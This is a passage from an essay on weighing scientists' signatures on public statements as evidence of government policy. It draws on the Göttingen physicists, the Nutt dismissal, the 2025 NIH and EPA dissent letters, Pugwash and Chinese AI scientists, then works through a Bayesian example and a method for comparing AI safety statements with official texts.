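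On 17 April Adenauer met five of the scientists, and the two sides issued a communiqué. In it the government repeated that it would not produce nuclear weapons of its own and so had no reason to ask the physicists for help. That was an official position, but it was not the whole policy. Early in May, at a secret conference, the government accepted an American proposal to equip NATO armies with missiles and other carriers for nuclear warheads that would stay under American control. A reader could not have learned this from the eighteen signatures.

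### David Nutt and the rules for British advisers

In 2009 the British government dismissed an adviser over a lecture. Although the case did not involve a signed statement, the dispute led the government to write down what advisers may say in public. The adviser, David Nutt, was a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of about thirty experts. In 2008 the council had advised the government to leave cannabis in class C, the least serious category of illegal drugs, but the government moved it to class B in January 2009. The council's formal advice therefore already differed from official policy before Nutt's lecture.

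Home Secretary Alan Johnson sacked Nutt on 30 October 2009. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that Nutt had said in a lecture at King's College London that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, had reprimanded him for earlier remarks.

Nutt gave the lecture in July, according to Garside's *Open letter to the Home Secretary*, written on behalf of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had commissioned the lecture. The Centre published an edited version in the autumn, just before Johnson dismissed Nutt. Corbyn's article dates the lecture to the week of the dismissal, but this seems to be a mistake. The chair of a government council had therefore been on record against government policy for about three months before anything happened to him, and the government's silence during that time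 did not mean it agreed with him.

Johnson said he sacked Nutt because he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's ability to give impartial advice, according to The Independent's *Sacked*. He also argued that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Many scientists thought this misunderstood the job. Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* that within a week two members of the council had resigned, the other 28 had arranged to discuss further action, and the government had ordered an inquiry into how the council worked.

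*Advising the UK Government*, an editorial reposted by the Media Awareness Project, reports that 90 senior scientists and advisers, with the charity Sense about Science, sent the prime minister a set of principles in November. The group asked for academic freedom, independence, and proper consideration of advice. The Campaign for Science & Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) went a little further by calling for a code of conduct for ministers.

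In December the government produced its own draft. Chemistry World reported that the draft called on scientists and government to "work together to reach a shared position", and that many scientists thought this inappropriate. If British advisers had to agree a position with ministers, an adviser's public statement would be reasonable evidence of what ministers thought, but the government removed the call for a shared position.

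The UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, published in its final version on 24 March 2010, allows independent advisers to communicate their advice to government publicly, even when it appears inconsistent with policy, subject to normal confidentiality restrictions. They may talk to the media independently of the government, but should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. Ministers should not reject advice before its publication, and should publicly explain their reasons if they reject it.

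A clause saying that government and advisers "should not act to undermine mutual trust" was kept despite protests from eminent academics. *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* (Corbyn, 2010) presents it as a condition for advisers who want to keep their jobs. The clause also applies to ministers and doesn't mention dismissal, but a minister could easily cite it when dismissing an adviser. Scientists' groups disagreed about whether they could accept it, according to Times Higher Education's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010).

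The Principles do not cover civil servants, departmental chief scientific advisers or other employed advisers, who have separate codes of conduct. It therefore helps to check which kind of British adviser signed a statement. A professor on an advisory council is free to contradict the government, while a department's chief scientific adviser has less freedom. An unretracted statement by a chief scientific adviser is therefore somewhat better evidence that the department tolerates its content.

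### Two letters from American staff

Employees' signatures are harder to interpret than those of outside advisers, because their employer can usually tell them what to do. In June 2025, staff at two American agencies signed letters opposing the policies of the administration they worked for.

The first came on 9 June from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. Its signers called it the Bethesda Declaration, after the agency's home in Maryland. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of NIH members condemn research cuts* counts 92 people who signed by name and another 250 who signed anonymously. They objected to the termination of 2,100 research grants worth about $9.5 billion, the loss of foreign collaborations, interference with peer review, a 15% cap on overhead payments to universities, and the firing of colleagues.

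*The Bethesda Declaration* (2025), available on the website of 27 UNIHTED, a group of current and former NIH workers, lists many signers with their job titles and institutes, including programme officers, branch chiefs and deputy directors. In the body of the letter, the signers do not state that they are acting in a personal capacity, and they write that they "speak for countless others at NIH". The letter opens with the words "we dissent to Administration policies" and is addressed to their own director, Jay Bhattacharya, but someone who saw only the list of names might think it belonged to an official document.

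Bhattacharya told senators at his confirmation hearing that dissent was "the very essence of science", as Ellgren (2025) reported for the Associated Press. In his reply to the declaration, quoted in The Public's Radio's *NIH scientists call on director to protect biomedical research*, he wrote that it had "some fundamental misconceptions" about the agency's policies, but that respectful dissent was productive.

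The second letter, the *Declaration of Dissent* (2025), came from staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They addressed it to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, and sent copies to members of Congress. They accused the agency of ignoring its own scientific assessments, using partisan language and promoting a culture of fear. Eos' *Dissenting EPA Scientists Placed on Leave* dates publication to 30 June and cites an early count of more than 300 EPA staff, 170 of them named. Other counts are lower, including about 270 current and former staff in a letter from Senator Van Hollen's office (2026), which 22 senators signed. People added their names over several days, and by 3 July all the signatures on the website had become anonymous, which probably explains part of the difference.

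The EPA staff included a disclaimer that they were acting "in our personal capacity, on our own time, and without Agency resources".

It did not protect the signers, and on 3 July the agency put about 140 of them on leave. Its press secretary announced a "zero-tolerance policy" for bureaucrats who undermined the administration's agenda. Zeldin accused the signers of writing as agency employees, under their official titles.

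The agency's lawyers had advised against this. Their emails appear in the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Betanzo v. EPA Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by one of the signers. Justina Fugh, the senior ethics lawyer, concluded that the employees were exercising their right to express opinions and were not misusing their positions. On 2 July, the day before the suspensions, employment lawyer Nate Nichols applied a 1968 Supreme Court test. Under that test, as he summarized it, the First Amendment protects a public employee who speaks as a private citizen, on a matter of public concern, and without interfering with the job. He thought the letter appeared to pass and that punishing the signers would carry "significant legal risk".

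Most of those suspended eventually received a reprimand or two weeks of unpaid leave. Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025) reports that the agency fired around 15 people in early October; the senators later put the number at 20. In a termination notice, the agency argued that the fired employees had public-facing roles that required "alignment with the agency's communication strategies".

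Six of them appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. Their case was still pending in May 2026, according to PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026). PEER is a non-profit that helps to represent them, so it is not neutral, but its comparison between agencies is useful. Most of the NIH signers faced no adverse action, and one spent about six months on paid leave before returning to work. Signers of similar letters at NASA and the National Science Foundation kept their jobs without penalty. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen signers on leave for eight months and then reinstated them.

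More lawsuits followed in the summer. *Former EPA staff sue over First Amendment firings* (Kaeding, 2026) covers seven former employees who wanted reinstatement and back pay. They allege that the EPA picked them for firing because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). In September the staff union also sued, claiming that the agency ended the union's contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signers (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). These are one side's allegations, and the courts may disagree.

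The two agencies' responses are a good test of the premise that a government would stop or punish statements it disagrees with. Bhattacharya and Zeldin both disagreed with their staff's letters. Bhattacharya left nearly all the signers alone, while Zeldin punished them, though only after they had published. If Nichols was right about the law, neither man had the power to forbid the signatures, so the mild response at the NIH was not strictly permission, let alone agreement.

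The plaintiff in the first of the summer's lawsuits, Elin Warn Betanzo, was both an adviser and an employee. She ran an engineering firm and sat part-time on the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, whose members count as special government employees. Under its charter, the council is to give "practical and independent advice". According to her complaint, she signed on her own laptop and did not use her council title. The EPA suspended her in July 2025 and dismissed her the following January, barely a year into a three-year term. A reader who learned of her post and took her signature as the EPA's view would have believed the opposite of the agency's actual position.

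### A signer who later took office

The NIH staff modelled their letter on one that Bhattacharya had co-written. On 4 October 2020, while he was a professor at Stanford University, he published the Great Barrington Declaration with two other epidemiologists, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. They argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm and proposed "focused protection" instead. People at low risk from COVID-19 would live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society shielded the old and the vulnerable.

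The American government's reaction was divided. Within days the health secretary, Alex Azar, met the three authors and said they had reinforced the administration's strategy. That same week Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, called them "fringe epidemiologists" in an email and asked for a published rebuttal. Federal health guidance continued to recommend masks and distancing for everybody, and state governors, who controlled most of the restrictions, set their own policies. In October 2020 Bhattacharya's signature was evidence of little beyond his own views.

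In April 2025 Bhattacharya took over Collins's old job. Some of the declaration's outlook had by then become official. On a web page published that month, the White House condemned prolonged lockdowns and faulted earlier governments for not focusing on the most vulnerable. In May the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced with Bhattacharya beside him that COVID-19 vaccines were no longer recommended for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. This resembles the declaration's division of people by risk, but the declaration had not called for any limit on vaccination.

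The declaration's main proposal does not seem to have become a federal plan. There were no lockdowns left to lift in 2025, and the NIH funds research but has no power over schools, businesses or vaccine schedules. An old signature is a decent guide to what an appointee believes, and his appointment suggests that the president found those beliefs at least acceptable. But only the government's actions after he arrived can show which of them have become policy.

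### Five authors whom a minister chose

A government can also pick experts whose views it already knows. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to review the science of climate change. All five researchers were well-known critics of mainstream conclusions about how dangerous climate change is. In their report, which the Energy Department published on 29 July, they argued that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good.

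Wright wrote in a foreword that he had chosen the authors and had exerted no control over their conclusions. Both statements can be true, because a minister who has read five people's earlier work can have a fair idea of what will be in their report without editing it.

The EPA cited the review on the day it was published, in a proposal to withdraw the agency's 2009 "endangerment finding". That finding, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University then organised a rebuttal of over 400 pages by more than 85 scientists. They said the review was not fit to inform policy, and that its five authors had cited selectively, misrepresented other people's research and used poor statistics. In September, in an assessment the government had not requested,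 the National Academies found the evidence of harm to be beyond scientific dispute.

Two non-profits, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued, relying on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory groups to have a balanced membership and hold open meetings. Wright dissolved the group in early September. In January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the department had broken the law.

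In this case, the signers' views are a roughly accurate guide to the government's, since the review resembled what Wright believed. But the evidence for this comes from the acts of officials, namely Wright's selection of the authors, his foreword and the EPA's proposal. The match was also incomplete. When the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding in February 2026, it based the decision on its reading of the Clean Air Act and stated that it had not relied on the review. Anyone who quoted the five authors as the government's reason for the withdrawal would contradict the government's own account.

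People also misread the number of names on each side. Eighty-five names against five is a strong reason to doubt the review's science, although the quality of the arguments matters more. The count is irrelevant to what the administration's position was.

### Whether advisers should sign

Johnson's objection to Nutt is the usual argument against advisers campaigning in public. If ministers expect their advisers to campaign against them, they may tell them less or replace them with more agreeable people. Adenauer's complaint was about expertise. The physicists knew what a hydrogen bomb does to a city, but deciding whether a small country is safer without one takes more than physics, and readers can overlook this when the signatories are famous.

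Some of the physicists had similar doubts. After the meeting with Strauß, Hans Kopfermann, Wolfgang Gentner, Haxel and Heinz Maier-Leibnitz thought the private letter had been enough. They did not want to interfere in political problems whose consequences they couldn't judge. Adenauer's remark about artillery seems to have changed some minds, because all of them except Gentner signed in April.

Colin Blakemore, a former head of Britain's Medical Research Council, defended Nutt, arguing that ministers who reject independent experts' advice "even before it is published" could not expect those experts to keep quiet. Private appeals can also fail. The Göttingen group had written to two ministers and met one of them before going to the press. The public, which usually pays for the advice, also can't judge a minister's decision to ignore it without knowing what it was.

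The British rule of 2010, that independent advisers may speak but should make clear in what capacity, seems about right. Adenauer's point is a reason to give less weight to the political half of such a statement, but not to forbid it. The case for restraint is much stronger for people who speak for a department every day than for a biologist or a drinking-water engineer, because an audience can't easily tell a press officer's private opinion from an announcement.

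An adviser's signature shows that someone with good access to the evidence, and perhaps to the officials, holds a view strongly enough to state it publicly. Quite often it also suggests that the government disagrees. Advisers who can speak to a minister directly can press their case in private, as the US presidential science advisers did over the nuclear test ban, and have less need of an open letter. The Göttingen physicists, Nutt and the American staff all spoke out against policies their governments had already chosen. When a statement repeats existing policy, an adviser's name adds almost no evidence beyond the policy documents.

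A signature can also help show what a government is able to do. The eighteen physicists could not speak for Adenauer, but they could say that they themselves would not work on a bomb. Anyone estimating in April 1957 how quickly West Germany might build one now knew that it would have to do so without Heisenberg, Hahn and sixteen of their colleagues.

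## Weigh signatures from countries where the state controls what scientists may say

The eighteen West German physicists published their declaration in April 1957 without asking anyone in the government. A Soviet physicist could not have done that, and needed approval from the Communist Party's leaders even to attend a conference abroad. Because a signature from such a country seems to have the state's permission, readers often take it for state policy. The Pugwash conferences are a good test of this assumption, because historians have since read the instructions Moscow gave its scientists.

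### Private individuals with twelve pages of instructions

The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Nova Scotia to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, including Joseph Rotblat, had called for such a meeting in a 1955 manifesto. Rotblat, the organisation's secretary general until 1973, writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that participants attend in a personal capacity and "represent no one but themselves". A small committee decided whom to invite. But in China, Czechoslovakia and West Germany, national scientific institutions acted as go-betweens for the scientists and their governments, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

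In the Soviet Union the party controlled participation from the start. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020), a chapter in a collection on the early conferences, *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), describes this using the papers of the Soviet Pugwash group. In April 1955 Russell sent a draft of the manifesto to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the only Soviet scientist among seventeen possible signers. Skobeltsyn replied cautiously but positively, and asked for a meeting to edit the text first. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee, the country's highest political body, had confirmed this answer. The meeting never happened and no Soviet scientist signed, so anyone who looked only at the names might have concluded that Moscow disapproved.

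The same Presidium approved the four men who went to Nova Scotia in 1957. Their leader, Alexander Topchiev, was a chemist, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a former deputy minister for higher education. Skobeltsyn and the biophysicist Alexander Kuzin went with him. The fourth man, Vladimir Pavlichenko, held a post in the Academy's central office, according to the Russian science news site Scientific Russia. He was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service.

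In an interview published by Spencer as *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat recalled that Pavlichenko changed what Topchiev said while translating it. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American participant who had grown up in St Petersburg, could hear the difference. Rotblat was speaking 37 years later, so the details may be off, but historians also identify Pavlichenko as a KGB man.

The Academy usually gave its delegates written directives before each conference. The directives for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, were twelve pages long. The Academy told delegates to rally other scientists behind a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, mention the launch of Sputnik in their opening statement, and maintain that civilian nuclear installations posed no danger. For the third conference, in Austria that September, it told them to get the meeting to condemn American and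 British operations in the Middle East.

Soviet scientists also received policy instructions outside Pugwash. In *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov found such instructions for the Soviet astronomers who went to an international assembly in 1948. One of the astronomers' tasks was to have Russian recognised as an official language.

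Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had drafted the West German declaration, was also at Lac Beauport, and like Topchiev he attended in a personal capacity. Von Weizsäcker had publicly defied his chancellor a year before, while Topchiev had twelve pages of instructions from Moscow. Under the personal-capacity rule, neither man could commit his government, but the rule does not show how freely either of them spoke.

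### How closely the Soviet scientists kept to the line

The clearest case of scientists signing a statement under orders came just after the first conference. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had pointed out that scientists abroad were increasingly calling for an end to nuclear tests, and that the party could use this. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee agreed on a press campaign and a large conference in Moscow. By 13 August, on the party's orders, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a five-page statement backing the government's latest proposal, a testing pause with no inspections. In September the chemist Nikolai Semenov told more than 2,000 scholars in Moscow that their government "stands on the same point of view as we do".

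These 198 signatures reflected the official position, because the party had organised them. But they added nothing to what newspaper readers already knew, because the government had made its proposal public in June. Some of the scientists, perhaps most, sincerely wanted the tests to stop, but the signatures are poor evidence of this because the list would look the same if they hadn't.

Even a signature given on government orders shows only the government's declared policy. Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958. That September, at the end of the Austrian conference, the participants issued the Vienna Declaration on the dangers of nuclear war, and Topchiev reported home that the Soviet view had prevailed in its wording. Ten days after the closing press conference, Khrushchev ended the halt and began a new series of tests.

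It is harder to say how far the delegates followed their directives in discussion. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, finds that the Soviet delegation's arguments at the 1960 Moscow conference fully matched the party's guidelines. The delegates said much the same in their own reports, but they were writing to the people who decided whether they could travel again, so they had a strong reason to exaggerate their loyalty. Lüscher also cautions that the directives show what the party wanted, but little about how much freedom the scientists had.

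Rotblat remembered that at least some of the Soviet participants had a good deal of freedom to speak. He divided them into officials such as Topchiev, who more or less presented the government's view; party members who followed the party's line; and a few who said what they thought. He put the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in the last group. As far as he knew, nobody got into trouble directly for speaking out, though people sometimes stopped coming and the others guessed why.

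Even Topchiev was more than a messenger. In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Rotblat argued that this would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined the invitation. Afterwards Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. If Rotblat's account is right, Topchiev's official request was good evidence of what Moscow wanted but hid his own opposition.

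### How the West read them, and how Pugwash answered

Many people in the West thought Pugwash was a tool of Soviet propaganda. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, write that its leaders had to guard against manipulation by Moscow while critics at home called them naive or communist stooges. After Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at the Austrian conference, some Western scientists complained that their Soviet colleagues merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev replied that the telegram showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government.

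According to Rotblat, Western governments decided after a few years that Pugwash was genuine and could be useful as a channel to Moscow, and then tried to use it for their own purposes. Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, so he was not a neutral judge of its independence. But the governments' earlier suspicion and later approval were both reasonable, because the party did use the conferences as a platform, and the scientists it sent could also take arguments back to influential people at home.

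This was Pugwash's defence. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the organisation's own history, explains that ideas from the meetings reached policymakers quickly because many participants advised their governments or had held high office, or would later do so. A Soviet dissident with no access to the Kremlin would have been freer to speak but much less able to pass ideas to the government. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* adds that some Soviet scientists did influence policy, at least while the party leader favoured them, whereas no independent peace movement there could.

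Rotblat thought this was also why the Soviet government let people like Artsimovich travel. It wanted real debate as well as official negotiation, and the West would have looked down on a delegation of "party hacks".

The defence is good, but it is about usefulness, and whether the talks changed any treaty is a separate question. A delegate's opinions don't become policy because he is close to power, but that closeness makes him a better judge of what his leaders will tolerate, so his willingness to sign a statement is decent evidence that they would tolerate it.

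### China's entry, absence and return

China sent one participant to the 1957 meeting, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan. In *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, the historian Gordon Barrett uses Chinese archives to show that the party closely managed China's involvement from 1957 to 1964. High-ranking officials helped to choose the scientists, shape their message and set their objectives. The scientists were to win over sympathetic foreigners and demonstrate solidarity with the Soviet Union. In 1960 they may also have been meant to open a back channel to the incoming Kennedy administration.

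A reviewer of Barrett's book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy*, notes that Zhou and others appear in it mainly as emissaries of the state. The reviewer still accepts Barrett's point that their trips gave them real opportunities for scientific exchange.

Barrett (2022), in *‘Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism’*, calls 1960 a turning point, when changes in China's domestic politics and position abroad altered its scientific outreach. China then stayed away from Pugwash for more than twenty years. Barrett's *Minding the Gap* recounts how Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin were central to efforts to keep a dialogue going. China formally returned in 1985.

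Chinese names were missing during those years because of a decision by the state, so their absence is no evidence that Chinese physicists had stopped worrying about nuclear war. Another country's government may sometimes cause an absence. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, quotes a press report of September 1960 in which Cyrus Eaton, the industrialist who had paid for the first conference, said that the next one would be in Moscow because the US State Department refused to admit Chinese physicists. This explanation needs some caution, because Eaton was a loud critic of American policy and Rotblat attributed that conference's delay mainly to the American election.

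### Three readings of a Chinese AI scientist

Readers of today's statements on AI risk have the same problem with Chinese signers, but without the archives. People tend to read such a signer in one of three ways:

- **Mouthpiece**: the authorities told the scientist what to say, or at least want it said.
- **Free expert**: the scientist says what they believe, as a professor in California might.
- **Expert with latitude**: the scientist keeps to the official line where the top leadership has settled a question, and speaks fairly freely where it hasn't.

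*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Substack, leans towards the last of these. It looks at what three scientists have said over the years: Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua University.

Some evidence supports the mouthpiece reading. The state backs both Huang's and Zhou's institutes, and the essay accepts that prominent people in China sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. The history of Pugwash shows that a scientist can carry detailed orders while everyone describes him as a private individual. No comparable orders about AI have come to light, but the Soviet ones took decades to emerge, so the lack of known orders is weak evidence that none exist.

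The essay gives a good reason to doubt a common version of this reading, that the scientists are putting on a show to convince foreigners such as Americans that China takes AI safety seriously. Most of the remarks it collects are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches at events in China with exclusively Chinese audiences. Nobody promoted them in English or in foreign media.

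Scientists who give speeches to Chinese audiences may still be following instructions, because a government may also want its own public to hear a message. In August 1957 Topchiev and Skobeltsyn published nearly identical articles in the Soviet newspapers Pravda and Izvestiia, as part of the campaign the Central Committee had ordered.

The Chinese scientists' own words are better evidence that nobody scripted them. In 2015, two years before the government published its national AI plan, Huang was writing about machines that surpass the human brain. In a 2021 paper, he and six colleagues suggested evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then wrote in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole brain would work.

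In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models larger than GPT-4. Two years later he said that people should respond to the risks by speeding up defences rather than slowing AI down. Officials drafting his positions would probably have made them more consistent. The Chinese government has also never announced such a pause, so his signature is hard to explain as a statement of its policy.

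The three also differ from one another. Zhou argues that safety and capability should advance at the same pace, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" after the angle of the line that equal progress would make on a graph. Zhang sees an inherent tension between the two, because a machine needs some freedom from human control to become more intelligent.

This variety is also consistent with experts speaking freely. But according to the essay, savvy people in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with the party's guidelines, so outsiders see only the disagreements that remain after this filtering. Experts who aren't following instructions can also have personal motives. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security technology, and the essay suggests that some experts talk about safety largely to look like visionaries. Experts in California can have the same motives.

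The latitude reading seems the most plausible because it explains both the variety and the lack of open challenges to the party. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can list what a scientist decided not to say. One test is whether experts keep disagreeing in public after the leadership settles a question. If they stop, they probably had latitude before, and if they continue, they are freer than most outsiders assume. A signature from 2023 should be read against the policy of 2023, because the room for comment may have changed since.

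### The posts of three frequent signers

Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and each is well connected in a different way.

Xue has the closest ties to the government. He is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, where he has been dean of Schwarzman College. He chairs the expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019, and he is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet.

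Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, belongs to the committee that Xue chairs, and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also served in a personal capacity on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in 2023 and 2024.

Yao's main posts are academic. He is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and in 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote him a letter praising his twenty years of teaching in China. Xue and Yao are also among the experts behind the AI safety association that China launched in 2025.

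None of these posts entitles its holder to speak for China, but they are relevant to whether the government allowed the men to sign. All three have a lot to lose, and Xue in particular must have a good idea of what it would object to.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a signature should change a reader's estimate of the government's position. For each position the government might hold, the reader multiplies the probability they gave it before seeing the signature by the chance of a signature if the government held that position. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the updated probability of that position. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

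Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that a government favours a statement, is undecided about it, or opposes it. In a country where the state controls what scientists may say, suppose also that the chance of a particular scientist signing is 0.40 if the government favours the statement, 0.30 if it is undecided, and 0.02 if it is opposed. Even when the government is in favour, the chance is well below 1 because the organisers may never ask the scientist, or the scientist may disagree or want changes to the text, as Skobeltsyn did. The three chances add up to 0.72, so if the scientist signs, the probability that the government favours the statement becomes 0.40 ÷ 0.72, or 56 per cent.

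Suppose that in countries with free speech the chances are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.28. The last is slightly lower because people there also prefer not to annoy those in power. Rotblat recalls, for example, that when Britain decided to build its own bomb, well-connected vice-presidents of the British Atomic Scientists' Association "put a virtual veto" on antinuclear statements.

| Government's position | Before the signature | Chance of a signature under state control | After a signature under state control | Chance of a signature with free speech | After a signature with free speech |
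|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the statement | 33% | 0.40 | 56% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Undecided | 33% | 0.30 | 42% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Opposes the statement | 33% | 0.02 | 3% | 0.28 | 32% |

When the state controls what scientists may say, a signature lowers the probability that the government opposes the statement from 33 per cent to 3. The odds that the government supports the statement rather than being undecided change only from even to four to three. The signature is therefore mainly evidence against opposition. It doesn't justify concluding that the government supports the statement, which on these numbers is only slightly more likely than not.

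Where scientists can speak freely, their signatures reveal almost nothing about their government. A signature from Beijing is more informative about a government than one from Berkeley because the Chinese government can prevent scientists from signing and the US government can't.

A missing signature is weaker evidence. If the same scientist under state control doesn't sign, the probabilities become 26, 31 and 43 per cent. Opposition is the most likely explanation, but it is less likely than the other two combined.

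Further signatures from the same country should usually count for less than the first, because a single official may have cleared them all, or a single order may have produced them, as one order produced the 198 signatures of 1957. If two scientists decided independently, their signatures would reduce the probability that their government opposes the statement to well under 1 per cent.

### Testing the assumptions

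The result in this example depends mostly on the 0.02, the chance that a scientist signs a statement the government opposes. In several situations, that number is too low or other numbers are wrong.

A government may force a scientist to withdraw a signature after a statement is signed. Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, led a working group at a Pugwash meeting in 1973 and signed its statement. Rotblat, who saw what happened next, told Spencer that a KGB man arrived and more or less compelled Emelyanov to withdraw his name. Someone who had seen the statement before he withdrew it would have wrongly concluded that Moscow would tolerate it. If a recent signature has a 0.15 chance of appearing against the government's wishes, the results are 47, 35 and 18 per cent. Comparing the list with an archived copy after a few months can show whether any names have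 been removed.

Signers may not know exactly what the state allows. Some will overstep by mistake, which makes opposition more likely than in the table. Others will sign only when they are sure of approval. If this caution reduces the chance of a signature under an undecided government from 0.30 to 0.10, a signature is fairly strong evidence of support, with probabilities of 77 per cent for support, 19 per cent for indecision and 4 per cent for opposition. It therefore helps to know who signed. Artsimovich's signature would have been weaker evidence of the Kremlin's wishes than Topchiev's, and Xue probably has to guess less about what is allowed than a young researcher does.

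A government may also want foreigners to hear something it does not intend to act on. A state that dislikes limits on its own weapons or AI systems might welcome its scientists urging limits on everyone, hoping that its rivals will adopt them first. If the chance of a signature under an opposed government is 0.25, the results are 42, 32 and 26 per cent, and the signature loses most of its value as evidence. When a scientist has said much the same thing in Chinese to Chinese listeners, the English statement is less likely to have been meant only for foreigners.

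Finally, the state helps decide whose names appear on a list. The Soviet Union kept the physicist Andrei Sakharov away from Pugwash until the late 1980s, and until then he could only write to the conferences. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how his 1982 letter never reached the meeting it was meant for.

Organisers also select, because they tend to approach people who are likely to sign, and if they ask enough people, someone usually will. Suppose they approach twenty scientists in a controlled country, each of whom decides independently with the chances in the table. If the government is opposed, the chance of at least one signature is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If it is favourable or undecided, at least one signature is practically certain. For a reader who knows only that somebody from that country signed, the chances that the government is favourable,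 undecided or opposed are then 43, 43 and 14 per cent, which is much weaker evidence than 56, 42 and 3. Organisers rarely publish the names of people who declined, but they may be willing to say how many they asked.

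## Compare the wording of AI statements with official policy

Even where a state controls what its scientists may say, a signature is only weak evidence that the government supports a statement. Comparing the statement with the government's own documents is more direct. The comparison can show whether the texts agree, but not why. China and the United States have both published enough about AI to make it worthwhile.

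1. Fix a date.
2. Collect the official texts in force or most recently issued on that date, in the original language if possible.
3. Rank them by authority.
4. Split the statement into separate claims and demands.
5. Mark each one as matched, partly matched, absent or contradicted, and write down which official text justifies the mark.

The result depends on the date of the comparison. In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing asked governments to register the most powerful AI models. US policy partly matched this demand at the time, because an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the correct mark for the United States is now "absent".

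Laws and regulations in force rank first, followed by statements by a head of state or government, ministry documents, and the output of standards bodies. Party journals, state media and advisers rank last. When two texts conflict, the mark usually follows the higher-ranked one, unless the lower one is much more specific or more recent.

Sentences need to be split because one sentence can contain several demands. In London in April 2026, scientists asked governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. Crossing a threshold would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". If a government accepted the thresholds and the testing but refused the legal compact, marking the whole sentence as matched would miss the part that governments find hardest.

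"Partly matched" covers official texts that support part of what the scientists propose, for instance by recommending a measure the scientists want to make compulsory. "Absent" means that officials have not addressed the point, and "contradicted" means that they have rejected it. Readers can easily confuse these last two, especially if they already believe that a government is hostile.

### The five International Dialogues on AI Safety

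The London and Beijing statements both come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to IDAIS, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

| Meeting | Hosts or conveners | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
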